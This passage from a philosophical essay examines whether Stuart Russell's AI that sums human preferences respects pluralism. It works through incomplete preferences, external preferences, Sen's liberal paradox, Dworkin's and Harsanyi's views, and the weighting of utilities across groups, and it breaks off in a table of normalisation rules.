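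Some decision theorists argue that rational people must be able to rank all their options. Suppose our Southtowner has the offer of staying with the $100. She can't rank moving below that, so she might agree to swap. She can't rank staying without the $100 below moving, so she might swap again and end up $100 poorer for nothing. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has used such a "money pump" to defend complete preferences. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Elliott Thornley answers that she can protect herself by never accepting an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. The paper also cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

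Summing can still determine a choice when some people's preferences are incomplete, if the machine works with ranges. Suppose Southtown must choose between keeping an orchard and building a workshop. Thirty-five people prefer the orchard by 1, 25 prefer the workshop by 1, and 40 can't rank them. If any utility difference between −0.5 and 0.5 fits each of those 40 people's choices, the orchard's lead could be anything from −10 to 30, so the sum doesn't determine which option is better. If 50 people preferred the orchard and 10 the workshop, the orchard's lead would be between 20 and 60, and it would win whichever differences in that range were assigned to the other 40.

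Russell's machine would have to be built with some care to work this way. It is uncertain about what people prefer, and Russell observes that when a machine cannot resolve such uncertainty, it can average over the possibilities and pursue the result as a definite objective. In the first orchard case, the preferences of the 40 would average to zero and the orchard would win by 10. But averaging makes sense when people have a ranking that the machine hasn't discovered. These 40 people have no ranking, so the machine would be deciding for them.

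### Preferences over whole futures

Russell's technical meaning of "preference" is much broader than a taste in pizza toppings, and it can cover the communal and moral concerns that a critic might call something deeper. In *If We Succeed*, Russell defines a person's objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A future can include whether a language survives, whether neighbours keep their promises and whether the town has honoured its charter. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a forum summary of *Human Compatible*, explains the idea by imagining that a person watches films of every life they might lead, from start to finish, and chooses one. Russell also suggests that people acquire preferences partly by absorbing those that would explain the behaviour of the people around them. A culture's values could therefore enter the sum through the members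 who grew up with them.

This is Russell's best reply, and it answers the charge that preferences are too shallow. In practice, though, nobody can imagine all those films, let alone rank them, so the machine must extrapolate from a few observed choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* shows that very different utility functions can fit the same choices. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may value apples more, but her behaviour equally fits a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. To extrapolate sensibly, the machine needs information about why people choose as they do. Two Southtowners may both prefer private plots, one because she prizes independence and the other because plots are cheap. If a shared garden becomes cheaper, only the second will switch.

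Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a preference as the end of a process. A person first evaluates the options under several concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health. She then weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, leaving some options unranked, and decides. These concepts are "thick", meaning that they describe a thing as well as praising or criticising it, whereas a preference is "thin" because it shows only that one option was preferred to another. They conclude that preferences are evidence about values and shouldn't be the target of alignment. Russell could accept much of this as advice about learning, but he would still disagree about the target, since he wants the machine to satisfy the preferences themselves.

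Whether summed utilities capture a group's values also depends on which preferences people report. In the paper's hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers measures how much they would enjoy the stories, but many of the same people might judge, all things considered, that copyright holders should have a veto. Preferences over whole futures would include that judgment. However, including such judgments weakens Russell's argument, because the more people care about how others live, the fewer choices concern only one group.

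### Fair principles in place of a single standard

Tasioulas doubts that any refinement of preferences will make them an adequate guide to values. Preferences can rest on prejudice or false information, and he thinks ethics is largely about what we should prefer. He says *Human Compatible* reaches that subject only in its last few pages. He also fears that adding up preferences will override individual rights. He doesn't think well-being is an end state that someone else could deliver. If it were, a government could provide it by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He thinks people and communities also need to take part in shaping their lives, which for citizens means governing themselves.

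Russell can accommodate part of this. People who value self-government prefer futures in which they govern themselves, and in *If We Succeed* he imagines machines standing back so that humanity keeps its vigour. Tasioulas would presumably reply that participation matters even to people who no longer want it.

Russell also has a more modest defence. In the passage from *Human Compatible* that Gardels quotes, he denies that the goal is to equip machines to resolve moral dilemmas. He says dilemmas have good arguments on both sides and machines could resolve most of them wrongly without catastrophe. Gabriel distinguishes minimalist alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which seeks the best scheme for a whole society or the world. Preference learning may be good enough for the minimalist aim. But Russell's claim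 that a sum respects every group's values is maximalist, and the modest defence doesn't support it.

People hold many reasonable and conflicting beliefs about value, so Gabriel starts by seeking principles for AI that they can endorse on reflection despite their differences, and a fair way of choosing those principles, rather than the correct moral theory. Summed utility may not meet this standard. A Southtowner who believes that some duties hold regardless of total utility might see the sum as somebody else's moral theory, even when it gives her town what it wants.

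An obvious objection is that people who disagree about values will also disagree about fairness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who also favour negotiated standards, answer that people can agree on a limited set of norms more easily than on a scale for ranking every outcome. They add that groups needn't agree at all about systems that have little effect on outsiders, because each group can run its own. This achieves much of what Russell wanted for choices that affect one group, without summing utilities. Fair procedures and summing may even lead to the same principles. As Neuman notes, Harsanyi showed that someone who maximises expected utility and has an equal chance of becoming any member of society would choose utilitarian principles. Whether fair-minded people would accept that description of their situation is also disputed.

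### Recent attempts to model values more richly

In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed alternatives to preferences. The most developed proposal comes from Edelman and colleagues, who call for "thick models of value". They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what can count as a sentence without determining what anyone says. The model would limit what can count as a value but leave people and communities to decide which values to hold. It should distinguish values from addictions and passing fads, represent shared norms and social roles, and apply the reasons behind a value to new situations. For example, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

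The same paper criticises written constitutions and behavioural guidelines for AI, because free text can mix values with slogans and doesn't specify how to reason from them. It points to early work that represents a value as a pattern in what a person pays attention to when choosing. It also outlines applications in negotiation, markets and democratic regulation, but its comparison of approaches rates thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Nobody has yet shown that such a model would handle Southtown's school or its tenants better than a careful model of preferences.

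Other recent papers mainly diagnose the problem. Many of them discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model towards the answers that people favour when comparing its outputs. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that such methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging, even when the developers aim to be pluralistic. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, goes further and opposes any alignment of AI with aggregated preferences, arguing that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. On that view, Southtown's unanimous wish would not be enough to settle a choice that affected only Southtown.

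*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that values and preferences form a hierarchy, and that ordinary human feedback treats a deep moral commitment the same as a surface preference. It also cites an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on text from individual Reddit forums and found that each community preferred the resulting answers. That result supports Russell's view that one method can serve groups with different tastes. But the experimenters measured success by what each community preferred, so the result can't show whether the models had captured the community's values.

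## Preferences about how other groups live

Suppose Southtowners bury their dead in their own gardens, while Northtowners use a shared cemetery and think everyone should. The graves don't affect Northtown's water, house prices or anything else there, and most Northtowners will never see one. Still, each of the 900 Northtowners dislikes the custom enough to lower their utility by 0.1 while it continues. Each of the 100 Southtowners gains 0.8 from it. The custom therefore lowers Northtown's total utility by 90 and raises Southtown's by 80, so a machine that maximizes total utility across both towns forbids it.

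A Northtowner's dislike of the graves is an external preference, meaning one about how other people live or what they receive. The result for one-group choices doesn't apply here, because Northtowners aren't indifferent. When utility is summed, a grave in a Southtown garden becomes a conflict between the towns, which Northtown wins because it has more people, even though most people would say the grave affects only Southtown.

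Southtown keeps its custom only if the average Northtowner's dislike is below about 0.089. The smaller a group is relative to everyone else, the lower this threshold. If a group of one million people valued a custom at 0.8 each, and the other eight billion people in the world disliked it by just over 0.0001 each, the custom would be forbidden because the total dislike would exceed the total value.

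Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recounts a harsher case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds it very disagreeable even to know that a small minority is present. A utilitarian calculation might well favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that such cases are unrealistic, since no real Nazi's desires were intense enough to outweigh the suffering of the victims. But Chang points out that the desires needn't be intense if enough people have them. He adds ordinary cases, such as immigration limits and laws against homosexuals, where counting intolerant preferences might change the outcome of a close decision.

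A sum of utilities cannot treat these preferences differently, because it includes only the amount of utility, not its source. Amartya Sen illustrated this with two changes, where each person's utility is the same under either one. In one, a government takes money from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Any rule based only on utilities must rank the two outcomes as equally good.

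### Harm and offence

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic answer. Mill held that society may coerce people only "to prevent harm to others", and he did not count disgust at another person's way of life as harm. He compared a person's attachment to an opinion with an owner's desire to keep a purse, and other people's offence at the opinion with a thief's desire to take it. He also discussed a country whose Muslim majority bans pork, and said that the majority's disgust is sincere but the public has no business interfering with personal tastes. He allowed society to forbid in public some acts that it must tolerate in private, so Northtown might have a case against graves beside the shared road.

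Mill's line is difficult to draw in terms of utility. A Northtowner who loses 0.1 to boiler smoke and one who loses 0.1 to the thought of garden graves have lost the same amount. To call only the first loss a harm, we need a standard other than the amount of utility lost.

Mill was a utilitarian, and he defended his line by its long-run benefits. He argued that people learn from one another's experiments in living, and that majorities tend to judge badly when they interfere in private affairs. The argument about bad judgment is somewhat weaker if a machine with a good model of everybody's preferences makes the decision. The argument about experiments still applies, but it supports a general policy of leaving customs alone. It doesn't show that the sum must favour Southtown once the machine has included those long-run benefits.

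### Personal spheres and unanimous preferences

A liberal might give each person a small private sphere and settle other matters by the Pareto principle. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even this combination can be inconsistent. His examples of private matters are the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which should be up to you even if a majority is "nosey" enough to care.

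According to the theorem, no rule that always identifies a best option can meet three conditions at once. The rule must work for every possible set of preferences, and it must satisfy the Pareto principle. It must also give each of at least two people some pair of options, differing only in that person's private affairs, for which that person's preference determines the collective ranking.

Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. In a retelling quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Prude thinks there is less danger if he is the one who reads it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort more, so he most wants Prude to read it and least wants it to go unread.

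1. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's affair. He prefers reading it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
2. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's affair. He prefers not to, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle ranks it higher.

The ranking goes round in a circle, and each option is worse than another.

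Summing utilities avoids the circle because numbers can always be put in order, but it does so by overriding the private spheres. Suppose each man has a utility of 10 for his favourite option, 6 for the next and 0 for the last. "Prude reads" scores 16, "nobody reads" scores 10 and "Lewd reads" scores 6, so the machine gives the book to Prude, who hates it. If Prude's feelings were stronger, the machine might leave the book unread. It could never let Lewd read it, since both men would rather that Prude did. The same argument applies to two towns if each is unanimous and cares more about changing the other's customs than about keeping its own.

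Sen concluded that the Pareto principle must sometimes give way. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed instead that people be allowed to trade their rights. Prude and Lewd could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. A liberal would have no more reason to object to this contract than to any other. Sen answered that Lewd couldn't check whether Prude had read it, and that people who believe in minding their own business might refuse to sign. Chang replies that if either man refuses on principle, the two no longer unanimously prefer the trade, all things considered, so the conflict with the Pareto principle disappears.

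In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, Sugden (2008) counts himself and the philosopher Robert Nozick among several critics who find Sen's account of liberty misleading. In Nozick's view, Lewd's right lets him open the book or leave it shut, but it doesn't give him control over a ranking of outcomes. When people exercise such rights, they fix some features of the world, and a collective ranking applies only to what is still undecided. This doesn't refute the theorem, but it offers another way to protect Lewd, which is not to let the machine decide whether he reads the book.

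### Whether external preferences count twice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that utilitarians should still add up preferences but count only personal ones, not external ones. He illustrated the difference with a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Counting external preferences as well is "a form of double counting", Dworkin said, because people's chances of getting what they want would then depend partly on how much others respect or like them.

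His argument is easiest to see with affection. Suppose two Southtowners apply for the last vacant garden plot, and each would gain 1 from it. One has ten friends in Northtown, each of whom would gain 0.1 from seeing her get it. The other has no friends, so she wins by 2 to 1, even though he wants the plot just as much.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out the friends' preferences would be undercounting, because it denies equal concern to people who care about others. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting begs the question, because the extra votes seem improper only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later said he meant the phrase "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as an argument in itself. The objection is even stronger in the case of the graves, where each Northtowner's 0.1 enters the sum once and repeats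 nobody else's utility.

Dworkin's other argument is that utilitarians can't be neutral towards some external preferences because of their content. A Nazi wants Jews to have less just because of who they are. Utilitarianism rests on weighing everybody's preferences equally, so a utilitarian can't be neutral towards a preference that some people's preferences count for less. Chang doubts that there is a strict contradiction here, since a utilitarian could think the Nazi's theory false and still count his preference. However, such a utilitarian would be acting partly as a "political pollster", carrying out views because they are popular despite considering them baseless. The argument also excludes too much, because if utilitarians must ignore any preference that comes from a rival moral theory, they must ignore egalitarian preferences too.

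Northtowners don't think that Southtowners matter less, and they may believe that shared cemeteries are better for Southtown too, so Dworkin's point about contempt doesn't clearly apply to them. Chang would exclude their dislike anyway, because imposing moral views on unwilling people is incompatible with equal respect. He thinks external preferences must have no weight, since discounting them only raises the number of people whose dislike is enough to forbid a practice. If Northtown's dislike counted at a tenth of its strength, its total would fall from 90 to 9 and the graves would stay, but a town of more than 8,000 people could still forbid them.

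### Ill will, envy and status

John Harsanyi at first proposed excluding only "antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argued that utilitarianism is based on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else. In his view, a sadist still belongs to the moral community, and all his preferences count except the hostile ones. According to Chang, Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences, even altruistic ones.

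In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell adopts the narrower exclusion and gives a small model of how people care about each other. Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a "caring factor" multiplied by Bob's well-being, and Bob's utility has the same form. If w is well-being, C_AB is how much Alice cares about Bob and C_BA is how much Bob cares about Alice, adding the two utilities gives

(1 + C_BA) w_A + (1 + C_AB) w_B

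The machine therefore gives Alice's well-being more influence the more Bob cares about her, which is what Dworkin objected to. If Bob is kind and Alice is selfish, Bob may end up with less. Russell says that Bob would be at peace with this, and invites anyone who finds that unrealistic to imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter.

Russell calls a negative caring factor "negative altruism". In a larger population, the influence of one person's well-being on the total is 1 plus everybody else's caring factors towards that person. If Northtowners disliked one Southtowner personally, a caring factor of only −1/900 (about −0.0011) from each would reduce the influence of her well-being to zero. If they disliked her slightly more, the machine could raise the total by making her worse off. Russell thinks designers may reasonably put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" here. In *Provably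 Beneficial AI*, his slides from the same year, he is blunter: "Zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)".

In *Human Compatible*, Russell is less sure about pride and envy, which he considers much more common than sadism. An envious person is unhappy about the gap between somebody else's well-being and their own, and a proud person enjoys a gap in their favour. Both can therefore gain when the other person loses, just as a sadist can. These feelings also lie behind positional goods, the economist Fred Hirsch's term for things people value partly because others lack them, such as an Olympic medal or the right accent. Nobody can rise in such a ranking unless somebody else falls. Groups compete for rank too, and Russell cites social identity theorists who hold that a group's standing is an essential part of its members' self-esteem. If Northtowners are proud that their library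 is better than Southtown's, ignoring their pride would mean counting only the value they get from its books.

One of Russell's difficulties is that it may be hard to separate envy from caring. In his model, it can be impossible. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 towards Bob but also loses 0.4 for every unit by which his well-being exceeds hers. (When she is ahead, she gains at the same rate from pride.) Her utility is then

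w_A + 0.5 w_B − 0.4(w_B − w_A) = 1.4 w_A + 0.1 w_B

A second Alice, who feels no envy and has a caring factor of about 0.07, would make the same choices as the first, because her utility is the first Alice's divided by 1.4, which only changes the unit. Removing envy would leave the first Alice with a caring factor of 0.5 and the second with about 0.07. Given only their choices, the machine couldn't determine which correction to make.

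Russell also worries that pride and envy, especially in their positive forms, self-respect and admiration, may be essential to self-esteem. *How to make AI that works, for us*, a BBC Science Focus article based on his ideas, leaves open whether machines should ignore such preferences.

Even if Russell solved the problem of envy, his exclusion wouldn't protect the garden graves. Northtowners dislike a practice and don't want Southtowners to be worse off, so their caring factors could all be positive and the 90 would remain. *Human Compatible* gives some weight to people who believe strongly in a moral rule, because their unhappiness when others break it "is a real consequence". Harsanyi's original theory might have removed part of the 90, since it left out people's impartial moral judgments as well as their malice, but it would still have counted a Northtowner who simply found garden graves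 distasteful.

### Desires about one's own life

Derek Parfit gave a different reason for leaving out some desires, one that doesn't require calling them bad. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, when he has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. The cure improves Parfit's life according to the theory that a person's life goes better whenever one of their desires is fulfilled. He found that implausible and compared the theory with another that counts only desires about one's own life.

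Parfit's answer to the question of what is good for a person also affects what a utilitarian should add up. If a grave that a Northtowner never sees doesn't make her life worse, her 0.1 drops out of the sum without anyone having to accuse her of malice, and Southtown keeps its custom by 80 to 0.

It can be hard to say which desires are about one's own life. Parfit also imagined an exile who worked hard to bring up his children well and will never hear from them again. If their lives go badly because of his mistakes, his desire to be a successful parent is unfulfilled, and that desire is about his own life. An old Southtowner who spent decades teaching the regional language could similarly count its disappearance as a failure in her life. But a Northtowner who had campaigned for shared cemeteries could say the same about the graves. She might also say that she wants to spend her life in a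 county without them. Chang raises a similar problem for Dworkin, who never specified what counts as a good that a person receives. If such goods include the satisfaction of seeing others behave properly, every external preference becomes personal.

### What the exclusions would discard

The proposals treat various external preferences differently:

| What the machine counts | Dislike of the graves | Malice | Concern for abused children abroad | Wish that one's culture survives |
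|---|---|---|---|---|
| All preferences | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| All except negative altruism (Russell) | Counts | Excluded | Counts | Counts |
| Personal preferences only (Dworkin, later Harsanyi) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded where it concerns other people's lives |
| Desires about one's own life (Parfit) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Counts if it is part of one's own projects |

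Excluding outsiders' concern for abused children abroad may not harm the children, even though it sounds monstrous. The children's own utilities still count in full, and a machine that includes them has enough reason to stop the abuse. On this view, it would be odd if their protection depended on how many distant people felt sorry for them. The exclusion does more damage when the victims' own preferences are a poor guide, as when children have learned to accept beatings, or when the machine leaves the victims out of the sum, as it might with animals or people not yet born. One remedy is to treat outsiders' concern as evidence. If many Northtowners report that Southtown's children are suffering, the machine should check its estimates of the children's utilities, which it can do without adding the Northtowners' distress to the total.

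Communal values are harder to protect because they are largely preferences about how other people live. Suppose everyone in Northtown meets for dinner every Friday, and Southtowners are indifferent. Considering only their own evening, each Northtowner would prefer to eat at home, with a strength of 0.1. But each also wants the others to keep eating together, with a strength of 0.5. Overall, everyone in Northtown wants to keep the dinners, and the plain sum favors keeping them by 360. A sum that leaves out external preferences favors ending them by 90. Leaving out those preferences was supposed to let each town live by its own values, but here it ends a practice that everyone in Northtown wants to keep and no outsider minds.

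This is Sen's conflict again, and Chang accepts that a theory based only on personal preferences violates the Pareto principle. He would give unanimous preferences priority and exclude external ones only when people disagree. That saves the dinners, but in its simplest form the rule lets a single Northtowner end them even though the other 899 still want them, because one dissent is enough to exclude the external preferences. Chang concedes that his proposed rules break some conditions that theorists usually impose, but argues that those conditions are too restrictive.

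Dworkin would also discount people's preferences about their own lives when those preferences depend on moral or political views about others. His example is an ascetic who wants less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner who did this would have a reason to make the ascetic consume more, and to discourage environmentalists who enjoy recycling because they think it is right. Chang would count moral convictions when they concern a person's own conduct. A Northtowner's refusal to be buried in a garden would then count in full, but her objection to a Southtowner's burial would not.

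### Who sorts the preferences

Excluding any preference requires somebody to split each person's utility into parts. *Human Compatible* acknowledges a considerable dispute about whether concern for oneself and concern for others can be neatly separated, and then sets it aside. A Northtown parent, for example, might want a school without Southtown children. That is a preference about her own child's education, but she might not have it if she weren't prejudiced. Dworkin recognised the same problem with voting. Ballots don't reveal why people vote as they do, so he wanted legal rights to protect choices where prejudice was likely to influence the majority.

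Russell has a particular difficulty here, because he writes in the same chapter of *Human Compatible* that AI researchers "should definitely not be in the business of deciding what human preferences should be", but a few pages later allows designers to reduce the influence of malice. He can reply that a machine may learn a sadist's preferences accurately without acting on them, so the designers haven't told the sadist what to want. But they have still decided which preferences will influence other people's lives. Few people outside the sadist's circle would object to discounting malice. If the designers also discounted moral disapproval, however, they would be taking Southtown's side on whether burial is a private matter, and many communitarians would say that it isn't.

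Northtowners could therefore deny that such a machine respects everyone's values, since it gives no weight to one of theirs. Southtowners could answer that respecting people's values means letting them live by those values, and that Northtowners remain free to use their cemetery. This liberal position is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from adding up utilities. Russell told Gardels that the sum "necessarily" implements the plurality of human values, but to keep the graves, he would have to add a rule about which values count.

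### Counting distress instead of disapproval

Some utilitarians would count people's distress about how others live, but not their mere preferences about it. On this view, a Northtowner who never hears about the graves loses nothing, and Parfit gains nothing from a cure he never learns about. If only half of Northtown ever thinks about the graves and feels worse for it, Northtown loses 45 and Southtown keeps its custom. An advantage of this view is that it counts everyone's suffering, whatever the source. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart took the same attitude to pleasure. He thought no pleasure was bad in itself, and explained our horror of sadism by the harm that sadists do.

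The majority in Williams's case does feel distress, however, so the calculation can still go against the minority. Williams suggested ignoring distress that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards, but then somebody has to decide which distress counts instead of which preferences count. Hare suggested that in practice it is better to discourage harmful desires and hope people change. Chang answers that a minority's safety shouldn't depend on whether the majority's feelings can change.

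Counting distress also creates bad incentives. BBC Science Focus notes that utilitarian policies can lead people to fake enormous feelings to get a larger share. Northtowners could gain control over Southtown by exaggerating their outrage, or by working themselves into real outrage. The machine could produce a better total by keeping Northtown ignorant of the graves than by banning the graves. Russell would also have to give up his broad definition of preferences, which covers whole futures, including parts a person will never experience. A Southtowner's wish for her language to outlive her would count only for the comfort or worry it gave her while she was alive.

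### Separate spheres

The remaining proposal is to give each person or group a separate sphere and let the sum decide only what falls outside these spheres. Alignment researchers have discussed a way of building this into the utilities. Before summing, the machine recalculates each person's utility as if everybody else lived exactly as that person would like. A Northtowner who had a utility of 0.9 with the graves and 1 without them now has 1 in both cases. She is therefore indifferent, and Southtown's own preferences determine the result.

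In a second round, the machine restores the original utilities and looks for agreements that make everyone better off than in the first. If payments could transfer utility between the towns without loss, Northtown might offer Southtown something worth 85 to give up the graves. Each town would gain 5. This is close to Gibbard's tradable rights, and it compensates Southtown, which under the plain sum loses 80 and receives nothing.

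Paying people to stop is not acceptable for every kind of conduct. If abusing children fell within Southtown parents' own spheres, outsiders would have to pay the parents to stop. The children therefore need spheres of their own, and somebody must decide where a parent's sphere ends. Status is another problem, because Northtowners can't enjoy having the better library unless Southtown has a worse one.

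The size of the spheres matters too. A sphere for each person suits Southtown, where people want to make their own choices. In Northtown, it would let anyone skip the Friday dinner, and if enough people did, those who wanted the whole town to eat together would lose what they valued. A sphere for each town would protect the dinners, but a Northtowner who wanted to eat at home would have to persuade her neighbours or move to Southtown.

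## How much one group's utility counts against another's

Once the machine has determined which preferences to count, it has to put them on a common scale before it can add them. In the garden graves example, each Northtowner's dislike was 0.1 and each Southtowner's gain was 0.8. Those figures assume a common unit of measurement, which can't be derived from people's choices.

Suppose the towns' shared grant can pay for a large pool or for vouchers. Each Northtowner has a utility of 1 for the pool and 0 for the vouchers, and each Southtowner has the reverse, so the pool wins by 900 to 100. Now multiply every Southtowner's utilities by ten. The new numbers describe their preferences exactly as well as the old ones, but the vouchers now win by 1,000 to 900. (Adding a constant to a person's utilities would change nothing, because every option's total would rise equally.)

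The mathematician Marcus Pivato (2007) concludes in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* that, strictly speaking, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory doesn't define a plain sum, and that people could manipulate such a sum by declaring their utilities in bigger units. Telling the machine to weight everybody equally doesn't help, because the instruction has no meaning until someone has chosen the units. Russell's result for one-group choices mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't require comparing insiders with outsiders, but the problem does affect his remark about conflicts. Any decision-maker would indeed face tradeoffs, but the weight given to each side can determine who wins.

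### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises:

- Each person ranks gambles in line with expected utility theory. The ranking is complete and transitive, it has no sudden jumps, and it stays the same if somebody mixes an equal chance of a third outcome into both gambles.
- The decider's overall ranking of gambles satisfies the same axioms.
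- The decider applies the Pareto principle to gambles. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The decider therefore ranks gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for each person. The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities, which real groups often don't.

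Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the result using an example with two people and fruit. The same proof works for a Northtowner, who would most like a pool pass and values a library card at 0.7, and a Southtowner, who would most like a garden plot and values a workshop bench at 0.4. Each assigns a utility of 0 to getting nothing. The decider's scale runs from 0, when both get nothing, to 1, when both get their favourite.

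1. Let w be the decider's utility for giving the Northtowner her pool pass and the Southtowner nothing. Let v be the decider's utility for giving the Southtowner his plot and the Northtowner nothing.
2. The Northtowner is indifferent between the library card and a 70 per cent chance of the pool pass. If the Southtowner gets nothing either way, the Pareto principle makes the decider indifferent too. The decider's utility for giving out only the library card is therefore 0.7w, and by the same reasoning the bench alone is worth 0.4v.
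3. Now compare two coin tosses. In the joint toss, heads gives her the card and him the bench, and tails gives both of them nothing. In the split toss, heads gives her the card and him nothing, while tails gives him the bench and her nothing. Each person has a one-half chance of a prize in either toss, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good.
4. The joint toss is worth half the decider's utility for handing out both prizes. The split toss is worth half of 0.7w plus half of 0.4v. Handing out both prizes is therefore worth 0.7w + 0.4v, a weighted sum of the two people's utilities.

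If both people get their favourites, the same formula gives w + v = 1. Harsanyi's premises place no further limits on the weights. A decider with w = 0.5 satisfies the premises, and so does one with w = 0.99, who would hardly ever put the Southtowner first.

The proof assumes that any person's prize can be combined with anyone else's. Harsanyi relied on this assumption but did not state it until 1992. Karni and Weymark use a condition called Independent Prospects, which requires that for each person there is a pair of gambles where that person prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. Without this condition, the weights may not be unique. For example, if two Northtowners had identical preferences, the decider could shift weight from one to the other without changing any ranking.

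Critics of the premises often object to the third step. The joint toss gives both people the same result however the coin lands, while the split toss always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone who dislikes inequality may prefer the joint toss and accept the Pareto principle only for certain outcomes. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that neither person has a reason to care which toss the decider uses. The economist Peter Diamond attacked a different premise in 1967. If a decider has one prize for two equally deserving people, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing the prize to one of them. But the decider's axioms imply that the toss is no better, because either way one person gets the prize and the other doesn't.

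### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Amartya Sen made a different objection in 1976, which John Weymark later formalised. Sen granted Harsanyi's premises but questioned what the numbers in the sum measure. As Karni and Weymark explain, expected utility theory restricts only how a person ranks gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represent that ranking conveniently, but if we cubed the number attached to every gamble, the cubes would represent it too. If a person's welfare corresponds to the cubes, a decider who adds up the original utilities isn't adding up welfare.

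Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate what could go wrong with an example in which each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people could have five units of well-being each, or one could have ten and the other none. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but total utility is about 4.47 in the equal case and 3.16 in the unequal one. The decider maximises summed utility, as Harsanyi's theorem says, but is a prioritarian about well-being. People with this utility function are also cautious, since each would rather have five units for certain than toss a coin for ten or nothing. The theorem therefore links how a decider should treat inequality to how people should treat risk, and it is compatible with more than one attitude to both.

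Russell might reply that his machine is meant to satisfy preferences and that he never promised to maximise welfare. But attitudes to risk would then affect how much people count in decisions that involve no risk. Suppose two people care equally about a library and a pool, except that one hates gambling. On a scale where having neither is 0 and having the pool is 1, the bold person values the library at 0.5 and the cautious person values it at 0.9. If the town replaces the library with a pool, the bold person gains 0.5 and the cautious person gains 0.1. If it just closes the library, they lose 0.5 and 0.9. It isn't obvious why a dislike of gambling should matter in either case.

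Harsanyi replied with an analogy to probability. A rational person has to act as if they assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when the evidence doesn't determine them. In the same way, a rational and impartial person has to act as if they compared people's gains. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to avoid such comparisons, but it doesn't show which comparisons are right.

The philosophers John Broome and Hilary Greaves suggest that well-being may have no definite quantities until we define them. Greaves compares it to a warehouse where workers can see which of two boxes is bigger, but nobody has said whether "twice the size" means twice the height, the face area or the volume. If amounts of well-being are indefinite in the same way, we can stipulate that equal differences in utility are equal differences in well-being, and the theorem then supports utilitarianism. A prioritarian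 could reasonably answer that a definition chosen partly because it gives this result shouldn't decide who gets the library.

Another reply starts from impartiality. If two outcomes that differ only in who has which level of well-being are equally good, then everybody's utility must depend on well-being in the same way. There is then one correct attitude to risk for everyone, and risk neutrality seems the least arbitrary candidate. But neutrality implies that an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing it all is no worse for a person than keeping what they have, which Broome finds implausible at first sight. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) report in *Fair Utilitarianism* that several recent papers have defended reading Harsanyi's utilities as measures of well-being, so the dispute is still open. Even if those papers are right, the decider still has to choose the weights.

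### Equal range and equal variance

One family of methods rescales everyone's utilities by a common rule and then adds them. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes work on such rules by Stuart Armstrong, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill. They wanted to help a person who is unsure which moral theory to believe, but the same mathematics applies when people disagree with each other.

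Suppose the towns, each treated as a single agent, must agree on one of four plans. Northtown values plans A to D at 1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Southtown values them at 0, 1, 1 and 0. Plan D scores zero under every rule below, so the table leaves it out.

| What the rule makes equal | Northtown's multiplier | Southtown's multiplier | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, from worst plan to best | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1.1** | 1 |
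| Gap between the average plan and the best | 1.38 | 2 | 1.38 | **2.14** | 2 |
| Variance | 2.38 | 2 | **2.38** | 2.24 | 2 |
| Average difference between two plans | 2.58 | 2 | **2.58** | 2.26 | 2 |

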